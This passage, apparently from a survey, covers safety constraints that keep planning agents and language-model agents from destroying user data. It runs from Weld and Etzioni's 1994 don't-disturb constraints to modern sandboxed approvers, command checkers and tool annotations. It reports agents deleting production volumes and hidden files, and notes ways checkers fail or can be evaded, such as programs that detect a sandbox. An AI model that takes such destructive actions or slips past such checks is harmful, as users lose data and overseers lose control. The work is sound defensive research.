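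The wording of the definition may be another sign. In the scanned text of the paper, the formula has to hold "for all sentences C", although C already stands for the one sentence inside the constraint. Read literally, this would forbid the agent to change anything at all. The phrase would make sense if it originally referred to all the sentences that make up the constraint. The scan garbles other symbols in the same formula, so it may have lost one here. A clean copy of the 1994 proceedings would show what was printed.

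The two readings also differ for ordinary constraints. Suppose a user writes dont-disturb(isa(f, file) ∧ private(f)), hoping to keep all files both present and private, but one file is already public. On the literal reading, the condition is already false for that file, so the agent may delete it. On the clause-by-clause reading, the agent need not make the file private but still may not delete it, which is surely what the user wanted. The two readings agree on the tape constraint, because an "or" is a single clause.

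Users can avoid the ambiguity by writing one constraint for each clause. The pair dont-disturb(P(x)) and dont-disturb(¬P(x)) freezes P on either reading.

### Precursors

Weld and Etzioni credited the basic idea to Robert Wilensky and Marc Luria, who had studied conflicts between a plan and a user's other goals. *Expressing Concern* (Luria, 1987) describes KIP, the planner of the UNIX Consultant, a program at UC Berkeley that answered questions about Unix in English. If a user asked how to move a file named paul to a file named mary, the program would recommend `mv paul mary` and warn that the command would delete mary if it already existed.

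To produce such warnings, KIP distinguished goals from interests. An interest is general, such as preserving the contents of one's files, and a goal is a specific instance of it, such as preserving the contents of one file. KIP was designed on the assumption that users had many interests they never mentioned, and it turned an interest into a goal only when a plan threatened it. A don't-disturb constraint similarly has a general condition with many instances, but Weld and Etzioni expected users to choose their own constraints, whereas KIP's designers supplied the interests.

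Luria also rated each possible conflict, which he called a concern, from one to ten according to how likely it was and how much it would matter. KIP ignored minor concerns, warned the user about moderate ones, and changed the plan or looked for another when a concern was serious. If it found no better plan, it could still recommend the flawed one with a warning, and the user could decide that the side effect was acceptable. This was reasonable for a program that only gave advice, since a person read the warning before anything happened. A softbot runs the command itself, so a warning alone would not protect the file.

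An experienced Unix user entered KIP's concerns by hand. Luria defended this approach as faster. Earlier planners took too long because they compared every effect of a plan with every goal it might threaten, whereas human consultants consider only a few likely problems. But a hand-written list protects users only from accidents that the expert foresaw. A constraint on an outcome covers any command that leads to it, as long as the agent has a correct description of what the command does.

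The other precursor came from the softbot group itself. *An Approach to Planning with Incomplete Information* (Etzioni, Hanks and colleagues, 1992) formally defined UWL, the language in which Rodney's hands-off goals were written. In the full-disk example, a hands-off goal for the existence of files would block all three plans, including the one that archives the paper first. The "or" in the 1994 constraint allows an agent to delete the files that the user can do without.

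Hands-off is close to what Weld and Etzioni say dont-disturb(P and not P) does, since both are meant to stop the agent from changing whether a fact is true. The 1994 paper added a definition that applies to any function-free sentence, a way to build the check into ordinary planners, and an estimate of how much computation the check requires.

### Rules that hold throughout a plan

Planning researchers have since adopted a different standard form for such rules. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the common format for describing planning problems. Its third version, written for the 2006 planning competition, added trajectory constraints, which are rules about the whole series of states that a plan passes through. One kind requires a condition to be true in every state, and another allows it to become true at most once, as in "no truck visits the same place twice". PDDL3 also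 has soft versions, which a planner may violate for a penalty set by numerical weights.

In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) studied a simpler case, in which a single "avoid condition" has to be false throughout the plan. A planner can discard any state in which the condition is true, but it may still spend a long time exploring states where the condition is false but every route to the goal makes it true. For example, an agent may have used up the last of the tape on scratch files, so that it can free enough space only by deleting the unarchived paper. They developed methods that recognize such states early, partly by learning from failed searches. In a large experiment, these methods often did better than simply discarding the bad states or rewriting the problem for an ordinary planner.

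A rule that must hold throughout a plan differs from a don't-disturb constraint mainly because it must also hold in the initial state. If the rule is that none of Gore's files may be readable, and his `.plan` file already is, no plan can satisfy it. The planner would reject even an unrelated order, such as printing a document. Two such rules can also contradict each other, which don't-disturb constraints cannot do.

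For any particular order, however, a don't-disturb constraint can be translated into rules of this kind. Each instance of the condition that is true in the initial state becomes a rule requiring that instance to stay true throughout the plan. The full disk gives one rule for the paper, one for the dataset and one for each scratch file. Gore's `.plan` file gives none, because its instance is already false. The rules cannot conflict, because they are all satisfied in the initial state. Planners built for PDDL3 or for avoid conditions could therefore enforce don't-disturb constraints if somebody repeated the translation for every new order.

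The translation can become very long, because a disk with a million files gives a million rules. Planning researchers call this expansion "grounding". A constraint compiler rewrites a planning problem so that a planner with no support for constraints can solve it, and many compilers ground the problem first. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (2025) offers a partial remedy with two compilers, LiftedTCORE and LCC, that keep the variables in place. Their output was much shorter than that of the grounding compilers, and a leading planner performed competitively with it.

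Even with a shorter encoding, the agent needs a record of which files existed at the start and which had copies, so that it knows which instances were true then. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* describes each problem by a fixed set of variables and a complete initial state, and the 1994 definition likewise assumes that W₀ is complete. If the agent's record leaves out a file, W₀ does not entail that the file exists, so the formula does not protect it.

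## How the 1994 planner detected and avoided harm

A planner that works backwards adds actions one at a time, each to achieve a particular condition. Weld and Etzioni's planner runs a safety check before it adds each action. It compares each of the action's effects with each don't-disturb constraint and computes the condition under which the effect would break the constraint. If no effect could break any constraint, the planner adds the action as usual. Otherwise it has four possible responses, which Weld and Etzioni named disavow, confront, evade and refuse.

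### The violation test

A function called violation compares an effect with a constraint and returns the logical condition under which the effect breaks the constraint. In Weld and Etzioni's example, the effect is ¬P, meaning that the action makes P false, and the constraint is dont-disturb(P ∨ Q). The function returns ¬Q, because once the action has made P false, "P or Q" stays true only if Q is true.

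Longer constraints work the same way. The constraint has to be in conjunctive normal form, a list of clauses joined by "and", and the effect is a list of facts that the action makes true or false. The function then does the following:

1. It takes each clause of the constraint together with each fact in the effect.
2. If the fact contradicts one part of the clause, it records the condition that every other part of the clause is false.
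3. It joins the recorded conditions with "or" and returns the result.

If the function has recorded nothing, it returns "false", which means that no conflict is possible. If the clause has only one part, nothing else could keep it true, so the function returns "true" and the effect always breaks the constraint. For rules about files, the results look like this:

| Constraint protects | Effect | The effect breaks the constraint if |
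|---|---|---|
| f is on tape, or f is a file | f is no longer a file | f is not on tape |
| f is on tape, or f is a file | f is no longer on tape | f is not a file |
| f is on tape, or f is a file | f is now on tape | never |
| f is on tape, or on the backup server, or f is a file | f is no longer a file | f is neither on tape nor on the backup server |
| f is a file | f is no longer a file | always |

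The function can handle an effect that applies to every file in a directory. It has more trouble when the planner has decided to delete a file but hasn't yet chosen which one, a choice that planners of this type put off as long as they can. The function may then return a condition that is too broad, and the planner may reject a deletion that would have been harmless for the right file. The planner's plans are still safe, but it can miss some safe plans. Weld and Etzioni believed that a version of the function without this flaw would take exponential time in the worst case.

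### The four responses

The planner can disavow a violation if the effect was already true in the initial state. Suppose a plan unpacks data into a temporary file, notes.tmp, and later deletes the file. The deletion makes "notes.tmp is a file" false, but that statement was already false when the user gave the order, so the planner adds the deletion without further conditions.

The planner can confront a violation that comes from a conditional effect of the form "when S, then E". It may add the action as long as the plan makes S false before the action runs. For example, before deleting the directory drafts, the planner adds the subgoal that figure.ps is no longer in it, and achieves this by moving the file. A planner with an accurate description of Windows junctions could have handled the script that deleted 48,218 live project files in the same way, by removing the junctions first.

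Evading requires an "or" in the constraint. If the violation function returns a condition R, the action is legal as long as R is false after the action runs. Under the tape constraint, R is "f is not on tape", so the planner must make sure f is on tape after the deletion.

R must hold after the action, and checking it beforehand does not guarantee this. Suppose a clean-up command deletes a file and also erases its tape copy. The file is on tape just before the command runs, but afterwards both copies are gone. The planner therefore uses goal regression, which means working out what must be true before an action for a given condition to be true after it. An ordinary deletion does not touch the tape, so the file only has to be on tape beforehand. No earlier state would keep the file on tape after the clean-up command, so the planner cannot evade.

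If none of this works, the planner refuses to add the action and backtracks to find another way of achieving the same condition. With no tape in the drive, for example, it might compress a dataset instead of deleting the paper. The agent refuses the user's order only if it finds no safe plan.

Weld and Etzioni apply the four responses to `rm paper.tex`, the command that deletes the unarchived paper from the full disk. The violation function returns "paper.tex is not on tape". The planner cannot disavow the violation, because paper.tex exists in the initial state. It cannot confront the violation either, because the command deletes the file unconditionally, so there is no condition S to make false. The planner can still evade the violation by archiving the paper first, or it can refuse.

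If the planner evades, it applies the same test to the archiving action, which passes because putting a file on tape cannot break the constraint. The archiving action's preconditions, including a tape in the drive, become new subgoals. If the planner cannot achieve them, it has to refuse the deletion.

### A gap in the disavow rule

As Weld and Etzioni state it, the disavow rule is too permissive for constraints that contain an "or". Suppose a dataset is on tape but not on disk when the user asks the agent to print a summary of it, free the tape for reuse and leave the disk as empty as before. The tape constraint protects the dataset, because "on tape, or a file" is true of it at the start. The planner could still produce this plan:

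| Step | On tape | On disk | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Yes | No | |
| Copy the dataset to disk and print the summary | Yes | Yes | No violation |
| Erase the tape | No | Yes | Evade: the dataset is on disk |
| Delete the dataset from disk | No | No | Disavow: it was not on disk at the start |

The last step destroys the only remaining copy, which the formal definition forbids. The rule checks only whether the step's effect, "the dataset is not a file", was true in the initial state, and it was. The rule should check whether the whole "or" condition was false for the dataset in that state. The condition was true, so the planner would have to evade or refuse.

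The problem is easy to fix, and Weld and Etzioni use the correct test when they explain how to plan for restore constraints. It does not affect constraints with a single condition, such as "f is a file", because the two tests are equivalent for them.

### What the check costs

One call to the violation function takes time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of parts in the constraint. Checking an action that changes five facts against constraints with 40 parts in total takes about 200 comparisons. The number of files on the disk does not affect the time, because "every file in d is deleted" counts as one fact with a variable in it.

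However, *c* refers to the constraint in conjunctive normal form, which can be much longer than what the user wrote. Suppose the user permits a deletion if any one of ten backup services holds both the file and its decryption key. This constraint has twenty parts as written, but converting it produces 1,024 clauses of ten parts each, or 10,240 parts. Simple constraints like the one for tape are already in this form.

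The responses also take little computation. Refusing takes constant time, confronting takes time proportional to the length of S, and disavowing takes at most one pass through the initial state. Evading takes as long as regressing R through the action.

The effect on the whole search is much harder to estimate. Each refusal removes an option, which can make the search faster. But a safe plan may then take many more steps, and confronting and evading add subgoals. Suppose the planner has four options at each of six steps, which gives up to 4⁶ = 4,096 sequences. Removing one option at each step cuts this to 3⁶ = 729. If the shortest safe plan then has nine steps, the number rises to 3⁹ = 19,683. Weld and Etzioni warned that the planner might even fail to halt.

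Search was already a weak point of the softbots. In 1995, Etzioni and Weld wrote that the Internet Softbot needed extensive hand-written rules to guide its planner through the goals it could handle. A constraint that blocked the usual way of achieving a goal could send the planner into parts of the search that the rules didn't cover.

### What the guarantee covers

Weld and Etzioni call an agent safe if it is guaranteed to obey its don't-disturb constraints. If the disavow rule were repaired, the check would provide this guarantee under the assumptions of classical planning. However, the violation function examines only the effects listed in an action's description, so it gives no warning about an effect the description omits.

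The command `mv paper.tex figure.ps` renames the paper and overwrites any existing figure.ps. If the description of the command mentions only the renaming of paper.tex, the function detects no threat to figure.ps. The plan passes every test, so the planner accepts the command and the user loses the figure.

The descriptions must also include facts that follow from other facts. Weld and Etzioni called this requirement unpalatable but standard. For example, a user of a real system might protect the condition "the thesis has a backup". The description of every command that can delete, overwrite or move a backup would then have to include the command's effect on that condition.

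Weld and Etzioni banned axioms, general rules from which a planner can derive facts, to keep the reasoning simple. This left whoever wrote the descriptions to work out those facts. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998), the manual for the first version of the common planning language, describes this burden as a complex software engineering problem. The language it defines includes axioms.

The guarantee also assumes that planning ends before execution begins, but Rodney ran commands while it was still planning. Etzioni and colleagues admitted that this "plays havoc" with the formal properties of their planning algorithm, which was otherwise sound and complete. The damage to safety would be smaller, because a don't-disturb constraint must hold after every action. An agent that stops halfway through a safe plan has therefore still done no harm.

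Missing information is a bigger problem for the check. If the agent does not know whether a file is on tape, it cannot tell whether deleting the file breaks the constraint, so it has to find out or treat the deletion as a violation. If it does not know that a file exists, it cannot check the constraint for that file at all.

### Implementation

The working softbot probably did not enforce these constraints, at least until mid-1995. In its reports from the time, the Washington group described safety as a design and a research goal. When Etzioni and colleagues listed what had changed since the first softbot, they named a more powerful planner, a move from Unix to the Internet and a graphical interface, and added that they had "formulated" a First Law of Softbotics. In a July 1994 article, Etzioni and Weld called the ideas unimplemented. They wrote that a safe softbot should refuse to make destructive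 changes, restore the world as closely as possible to its original state, limit its use of valuable resources, and block human actions with unintended consequences.

In a May 1995 article, Etzioni and Weld listed the softbot's modules and their approximate shares of the code: 10 percent for the task manager, 25 for the planner, 25 for the database of observations, 30 for the models of commands and services, and 10 for supporting code. None of these is a safety module, but that alone proves little because the 1994 check belongs inside the planner. However, Etzioni and Weld also named "softbot safety systems" among the most pressing research challenges and said that researchers still needed techniques to stop an agent from inadvertently harming its owner.

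The hands-off goals in Rodney's language came closest to a working constraint. Etzioni and colleagues show how to write a hands-off goal that forbids all deletion, but they do not describe a run in which it stopped Rodney from deleting something. When Weld and Etzioni discuss clean-up, they refer to "cases we have investigated", such as searching old mail files and compressing them again afterwards. These were probably examples worked out on paper, since the ideas were unimplemented according to the July article.

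The tape constraint reappeared in 1998 in the PDDL manual, written by a committee that included Weld. PDDL allowed safety constraints in the definition of a planning domain, which describes the actions available in a whole family of problems, and the manual's example protects files that have no copy on tape. The manual grew out of the one for UCPOP, a planner from the University of Washington. It includes safety constraints in the set of features it labels as UCPOP's, so UCPOP had probably gained some support for them by then. The Internet Softbot's planner extended UCPOP, but this does not show that the softbot ever used such constraints on real files.

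Ghallab and colleagues also use a different definition, which allows a plan to break a safety constraint along the way if the condition is true again at the end. Under this definition, an agent could delete the only local copy of figure.ps and then download another from a colleague's machine. The 1994 rule sensibly forbids this plan, since the download might fail. The new rule is closer to a restore constraint, except that the user's instruction does not override it.

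The manual is also inconsistent about damage that already exists. It allows a plan only if no safety constraint is false at the end. But it repeats the 1994 example of a `.plan` file that is already readable, which the agent need not protect. If the agent leaves that file readable, a constraint that all files be private would still be false at the end, so the rule would reject the plan. Checking each file separately against the initial state, as in 1994, would resolve this.

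According to *PDDL papers*, a page from ICAPS, the main conference on automated planning, the version of PDDL for the 2000 planning competition dropped safety constraints, along with many other features that the 1998 competition had not used. The 1998 competition therefore provides no evidence of how well planners handled safety constraints.

### Uncertain effects and agents that learn

In 2002, David Pynadath and Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California published a direct response to Weld and Etzioni's paper, which is subtitled "a call to arms". They worked on adjustable autonomy, in which an agent varies how much it decides for itself. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) explain in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* that such an agent transfers decisions to others, usually its human users, in key situations. Pynadath and Tambe saw two weaknesses in earlier work.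 It dealt with one agent and one person at a time, so its assumptions failed for teams. It also relied on the agent's own calculation to balance deciding for itself against transferring decisions, while the people affected wanted safety guarantees that might go beyond that calculation.

Pynadath and Tambe's agents plan with Markov decision processes, in which an action can lead to several states, each with a known probability, and numerical rewards express how good the results are. The planner computes a policy, which specifies the best action in every state. This is a form of the utility-based planning that Weld and Etzioni had decided against. Pynadath and Tambe kept the utilities and added four types of safety constraint, which forbid or require certain behaviors. They modified the standard algorithms for computing an optimal policy so that the policy obeys the constraints, proved the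 new algorithm correct, and reported results from a real-world deployment.

An invented example shows why an agent with a utility function might still need constraints. Suppose deleting a file at once is worth 10 points, and asking the user first is worth 6 because of the delay. There is a 2 percent chance that the file is the only copy, in which case deleting it subtracts 100 points. The expected value of deleting is 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 8, so an agent that maximizes expected value deletes the file without asking. It will destroy an only copy about once in fifty such decisions. A constraint against any action that might destroy an only copy makes the agent ask, regardless of the point values or the exact probability.

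Uncertainty also makes constraints harder to write. In the 1994 model, the planner can predict exactly what an action will do in a given state. But if every write to a disk has a tiny chance of corrupting a file, a ban on any risk of corruption forbids all writing, and a less strict rule has to specify how much risk is acceptable. Don't-disturb constraints cannot conflict with one another, but rules that require behavior can conflict with rules that forbid it. For example, an agent that must ask its user before canceling a meeting, and must never contact the user at night, cannot cancel a meeting at midnight without breaking one of the rules.

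Learning creates another difficulty, because an agent can change its behavior after somebody has checked it. Diana Gordon's *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000) deals with agents that adapt their plans while carrying them out. The agents formally verify a plan before using it and after each change, and repair it if it no longer obeys the rules. Repeated verification is slow, so Gordon identified some kinds of change that can never break certain kinds of rule and so need no new check. For other changes, she developed faster methods that recheck only what the change could have affected.

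## Knowing what a tool call will change

The violation test can detect a harmful deletion only if the planner knows what the deletion will change and what is true when it runs. For `rm paper.tex`, the planner needs an effect model (a description of the command's effects that is available before execution) and needs to know whether paper.tex is on tape. A softbot stored both kinds of knowledge in a form its planner could use. A language-model agent usually has only a short description of each tool. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) reproduces one for a shell tool, which gives the side effects as "anything the command does" and warns that the tool does not track which files a command touched.

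### Effects that the text of a call leaves out

A softbot designer might have described four typical calls as follows:

| Call | Effects to list | State they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf $BUILD/*` | For every entry in the directory that BUILD names, if its name does not begin with a dot, the entry and everything under it no longer exist | The value of BUILD, the directory's contents, any links |
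| `DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 7` | Customer 7 no longer exists; for every row in another table, if it refers to customer 7 and the reference cascades, the row no longer exists | The table definitions and the rows |
| `volumeDelete(v)` | Volume v no longer exists; for every backup, if v holds it, the backup no longer exists; for every service, if it keeps its data on v, the data no longer exists | Where the backups are and which services use v |
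| A click on "Delete" | For every item, if it is selected, it no longer exists | The selection, including items scrolled out of view |

The shell replaces the variable BUILD and the wildcard `*` before `rm` starts. If BUILD is unset, the command becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes everything the user has permission to delete. If an entry in the directory is a symbolic link, `rm` deletes the link, not its target. But if BUILD itself names a link to the live project, the wildcard expands to the live project's files and `rm` deletes them. The Windows script that followed junctions treated links differently, so each program needs its own description.

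The SQL statement specifies one row to delete, but the definition of the orders table determines what else happens. If its reference to the customers table uses `ON DELETE CASCADE`, the database also deletes the customer's orders, and the cascade can continue into tables that refer to orders. With `RESTRICT`, the deletion fails as long as the customer has orders. With `SET NULL`, the orders remain but no longer show which customer placed them. An agent can read the table definitions and count the affected rows before deleting anything. Triggers, which are procedures that run automatically when a row changes, need separate descriptions.

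The cloud call contains only an identifier. A provider may delete a volume's backups along with the volume, as PocketOS discovered, and the agent has to learn this from the documentation. A graphical agent's click may contain even less, just a pair of screen coordinates.

### Annotations in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a server offer tools to any compatible host, the application that runs the model. Stein analyzed 177,436 such tools and found that those that modify outside environments rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026 (cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, 2026).

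A server can attach four hints to each tool. The project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), gives their meanings and defaults:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, and do not only add | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
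| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with outside entities | True |

A truly read-only tool has no effects on the world, so it passes every violation test. The destructive hint is less useful because it does not identify what the tool might destroy. A tool that only adds things can also break a constraint. For example, giving a colleague access to Gore's files only adds a permission, but it breaks a constraint against making those files readable to anyone else.

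The hints also stay the same for every call, so a tool that accepts any SQL statement has the same hints for a harmless query as for the deletion of customer 7. Model Context Protocol lists a draft proposal for checks before a call, and whether to add annotations that vary by call is still an open question.

Many servers provide no hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers and found no annotations on 1,626 of their 2,766 tools, or 58.8 percent. Of the 194 servers that offered tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none. A host that follows the cautious defaults has to treat every unannotated tool as potentially destructive, even one that only looks up the weather.

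A server can also mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. The specification therefore tells hosts to trust such hints only if they trust the server, and the project's blog advises developers to use deterministic controls for safety guarantees. Even a correct hint makes no difference if the host ignores it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source hosts had no approval step in their default setup.

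### Static analysis of shell commands

Static analysis examines a command or script without running it. The simplest checkers compare the text with a list of dangerous patterns, but a rule against `rm` does not stop `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. In 52 of them, a contributing cause was a filter that judged the command's text rather than its effects.

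*CARE* (2026) presents a more thorough checker that undoes any disguise in a command before scoring it. In one example, a command stores the parts of `rm -rf /var/log/*` in separate variables, and the checker reassembles them and blocks the deletion. The checker refers uncertain cases to a language model.

This does not help when the harmful instructions are in a file that the command calls. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user makes an ordinary request, such as deploying a project with the supplied tool, but the tool also deletes or overwrites a protected file. The tasks ended in harm 71.6 percent of the time without any check and 69.6 percent of the time with CARE. They give the example of `make clean && make`, which deletes only compiled files in one workspace but source code and Git history in another, because `clean` is defined in each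 project's Makefile.

A deeper analysis needs effect models of individual commands, such as those the Washington team wrote for Rodney. Shseer, a tool that finds file-system bugs in shell scripts, also relies on such models, and its developers used to write them by hand. Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues (2025), in *Caruca*, automated the work:

1. A language model reads the command's manual and lists its options and the types of its arguments.
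2. A program generates calls with up to four options and pairs them with different file-system states. For example, a path may lead to a file, to a directory or to nothing.
3. It runs each combination in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and records every file the command reads, writes or deletes.
4. From these records, it derives the command's preconditions and effects.

For `rm` alone, Caruca generated 8,749,056 combinations. Its models were correct for 59 of 60 commands, and some included conditions missing from the handwritten models. The language model only interprets the manual, so its errors about what a command does cannot enter the effect model directly.

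Caruca does not vary environment variables, so its models miss any behavior that depends on them. It produced partial models within an hour for 103 of 120 commands, which is practical for a standard utility but too slow for a script that the agent has just written. Users can request a model of one particular call, but Caruca still has to run the call to produce it.

### Previews and dry runs

Some programs can show what they would do without doing it. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete, and `rsync --dry-run` lists the files it would transfer. An agent can preview a SQL deletion by opening a transaction, running the statement, counting the rows left in each protected table and rolling the transaction back. This reveals cascades, because the database carries them out before the rollback. However, the rollback cannot recall a message that a trigger has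 already sent to another system, and the preview may temporarily lock rows that a live application needs.

A preview also shows only what its programmer designed it to. `make -n clean` prints the commands that `make clean` would run, so it would show a line such as `rm -rf src .git`. If the Makefile calls a compiled program instead, the preview prints only the program's name. The common GNU version of `make` even runs some lines during a preview, including any that begin with a plus sign.

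### Running the command in a copy

*NaSh* (Achalla and Kumar, 2025) describes shell work as a cycle of writing a command, running it, inspecting the result and, if necessary, reverting it. It explains that people work this way because changes to files and other outside state are hard to reason about and test. A harness can run the same cycle on a copy of that state, so the first attempt does no damage.

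Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, saves a snapshot of the agent's container (an isolated environment with its own files) and runs the proposed command there with the network switched off. It records changes to files, reads of protected data and attempted connections, and condenses them into a report with a median size of 0.9 KB. A second language model, the approver, compares the report with the user's request. If the approver allows the command, the container keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

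To measure false alarms, Wu and colleagues gave each dangerous task a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They also tested the approver with less information:

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | – |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
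| The same, plus effects observed in the copy | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Observation reduced false alarms from 63 of the 102 safe twins to one. Prediction did not reduce them, because it left the approver uncertain. There were four harmful outcomes with prediction and eight with observation, but each task ran only once, so this difference is too small to show that prediction is better at preventing harm.

An approver also has to interpret the effects correctly. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, the report of observed effects reduced its false alarms from 53.9 to 4.9 percent, but the share of harmful outcomes rose from 25.5 to 33.3 percent. Zhong and colleagues found a similar problem with YoloFS, a file system that shows the agent which files each command changed and lets it return to an earlier state. Claude Code undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In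 one of the other three, a script copied the source code to a staging folder and deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but considered it normal for a deployment. A don't-disturb constraint on source files would have caught the deletion without anyone having to judge whether it was normal.

A constraint also works only if the effects are observed in enough detail. In one of Wu and colleagues' cases, a database migration, `make migrate`, also drops three tables. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 KB, and the approver correctly suspected data loss. But the tool had also run `VACUUM`, a command that returns unused space to the disk. If this was a SQLite database, as the file name and command suggest, the file would normally have stayed the same size without that step, and the approver would not have had that clue. To enforce a constraint on particular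 tables or rows, a checker would have to open the database before and after the run and compare the contents.

Running a command on a copy of the file system does not show what it would change elsewhere. *ShellVis* (2026), which simulates a script's changes to files while a programmer writes it, does not simulate effects such as network requests, print jobs, or changes to the clipboard and running processes. Caper would report that a command tried to contact Railway, but not that the request would delete a volume and its backups. To show the deletion in advance, the provider would have to offer a preview or a test account with the same structure. A program can also behave differently when it detects a sandbox, or delay its harmful step until after the test run.

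### Prediction by a language model

When no copy is available, as with most websites, a model can try to predict the result of a tool call. *SafePred* (2026) has a model describe the current screen, predict what the next action will change and flag anything irreversible. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) trains a model to predict the next state of the interface, and finds that agents benefit more from knowing about structural changes, such as a menu opening, than from accurate pixels. But neither kind of information shows whether a deletion also removes a backup.

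Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, show that the screen is often not enough to predict what an action will do. They built 800 pairs of situations in Android apps in which the screen and the next action are identical but the outcomes differ. The hidden difference is in a file's location, the clipboard's contents, the order of a list or the state of a timer. When they replayed both situations in 25 of the pairs three times each, all 150 runs gave the expected outcome, so chance does not explain the differences.

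A model given only the screen and the action receives the same input for both members of a pair, so if it always gives the same answer to the same input, it can be right about at most one of them. If the two outcomes are equally likely, its best prediction gives each a probability of one half. This leaves one bit of prediction error, which a larger model or training set cannot remove while the input stays the same.

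Giving the model the earlier steps helps because they may show that the agent moved a file or copied a password. But Liu and colleagues found that models sometimes attributed a change to the wrong object, even when the history stated it explicitly. If the history shows that one of two folders was backed up, this mistake could lead the agent to delete the other one.

### Knowing that the list is complete

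To satisfy a constraint on all files, an agent must also know which files exist. Suppose an agent wants to delete the directory `drafts` under the tape constraint. It runs `ls`, sees `paper.tex` and `figure.ps`, archives both and deletes the directory. But `ls` omits names that begin with a dot, so the agent did not archive `.notes` and has destroyed the only copy. The effect model was correct, since it covered every file in the directory, but the agent mistook a partial list of those files for a complete one.

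The softbot group's solution was local closed-world knowledge, which Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, built into the XII planner. XII treated a fact missing from its records as false only for places it had fully examined. It kept one database of facts and another that recorded where those facts were complete. After running `ls -a /tex`, which does list names that begin with a dot, it stored each file it found and added this entry to the second database:

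> LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

The entry means that the softbot knows every file f whose parent directory is /tex. To determine whether foo is in /tex, the planner looks for foo in the first database. If foo is missing, the planner checks the second database. The answer is "false" if the second database contains the entry above, and "unknown" if it doesn't.

The planner could satisfy a goal about all files in two ways. It could use one action that covers them all, such as `chmod g+r *`, which makes the files that match the wildcard readable to a group without requiring a list of their names. Or it could obtain a complete list and handle each file separately. An agent under the tape constraint has the same two options. It can archive the whole directory in one step, hidden files included, or it can list every file and check each one against a complete tape catalog. A partial catalog would leave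 some files as "unknown", and the agent would have to look them up or archive them again.

An agent can also lose complete knowledge through its own actions. In an example from Golden and colleagues, a softbot knows the length of every file in a directory. If it compresses one of them, it no longer knows that file's length, and it may not know the length of a file it moves in. The planner treated such losses as threats and could respond by measuring the new file. Moving a file out posed no threat, because the softbot still knew the lengths of the remaining files. Under the tape constraint, an agent that moved a file into drafts after checking the catalog would need to check again.

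The group developed this method mainly to save work. On 22 problems that involved finding and moving files, the softbot executed 55 steps with the method and 724 without it. Without the method, it also failed to finish eight problems within the time limit. The group's later article *Sound and Efficient Closed-World Reasoning for Planning* reports that the method made over 99 percent of the desired inferences, at about 2 milliseconds each. The missed inferences don't make the agent less safe, because the method is sound but incomplete. When it fails to draw a conclusion, the answer stays "unknown" and the agent only has to look again.

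A language-model agent has the output of `ls` in its prompt, but it ordinarily has no separate record of whether that output was complete. A search tool may return only the first 100 of 3,000 matches, or a harness may shorten a long result before the model sees it. Caper's reports address a related problem by stating how many events the system observed, included and left out. A harness could attach similar counts to every list of files, rows or volumes, and a checker could then reject a rule about "all" of them when the list was partial.

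### Mistaking production for staging

Marking a fact as unknown gives an agent a reason to investigate it, which a false belief does not. If an agent has recorded a production volume as a staging volume, the violation test finds no conflict with a rule that protects production, so it allows the deletion. PocketOS lost its volume after an agent made this kind of guess.

To establish that a volume is safe to delete, the agent has to show that no production service uses it, which requires a complete list of those services. Finding a staging service attached to the volume doesn't rule out that a production service uses it too. If the agent's token is limited to staging, a query may return a list that looks complete but contains only staging services. The provider's administrative interface, or an inventory that people maintain, would be a better source.

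Mistakes with databases often come from connecting to the wrong one. A program may read the database's address from an environment variable that a developer has left pointing to the production system. Looking at the data may not reveal the mistake, since companies often fill their staging databases with copies of production records. The agent should find out which server and database it is connected to and compare them with a trusted list. Caper's report includes the destination of each attempted connection, so an approver would see the address but not which system it belongs to.

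### Changes between the check and the execution

Correct information can also become outdated. An agent might confirm that every file in drafts is on tape, then delete the directory five minutes later, after the user has saved a new chapter there. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error.

XII's design assumed that the world changed more slowly than the planner planned and acted. The actual softbot relaxed this assumption by giving its beliefs expiration times and recovering from errors caused by outdated ones. Recovery works well for a failed download but is less useful for `rm`, since the agent may discover the error only after the file is gone.

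The risk grows with the delay. If other people change a folder at random moments, on average *r* times an hour, the probability of at least one change during a delay of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−rt). At six changes an hour, the probability is about 0.5 percent during Caper's median approval time of 3.2 seconds and 95 percent during a half-hour wait for a person's approval. Most such changes would be irrelevant to the constraint, but the agent cannot know this without checking again.

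Some harnesses already require a new check in certain cases. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* describes one in which the agent has to reread a file before editing it if a shell command has modified the file. Caper avoids a second run by keeping the result of the run that the approver examined, so what the approver saw is what happened inside the container. But if people keep working on the original files, the harness still has to check for their changes before it copies the result back.

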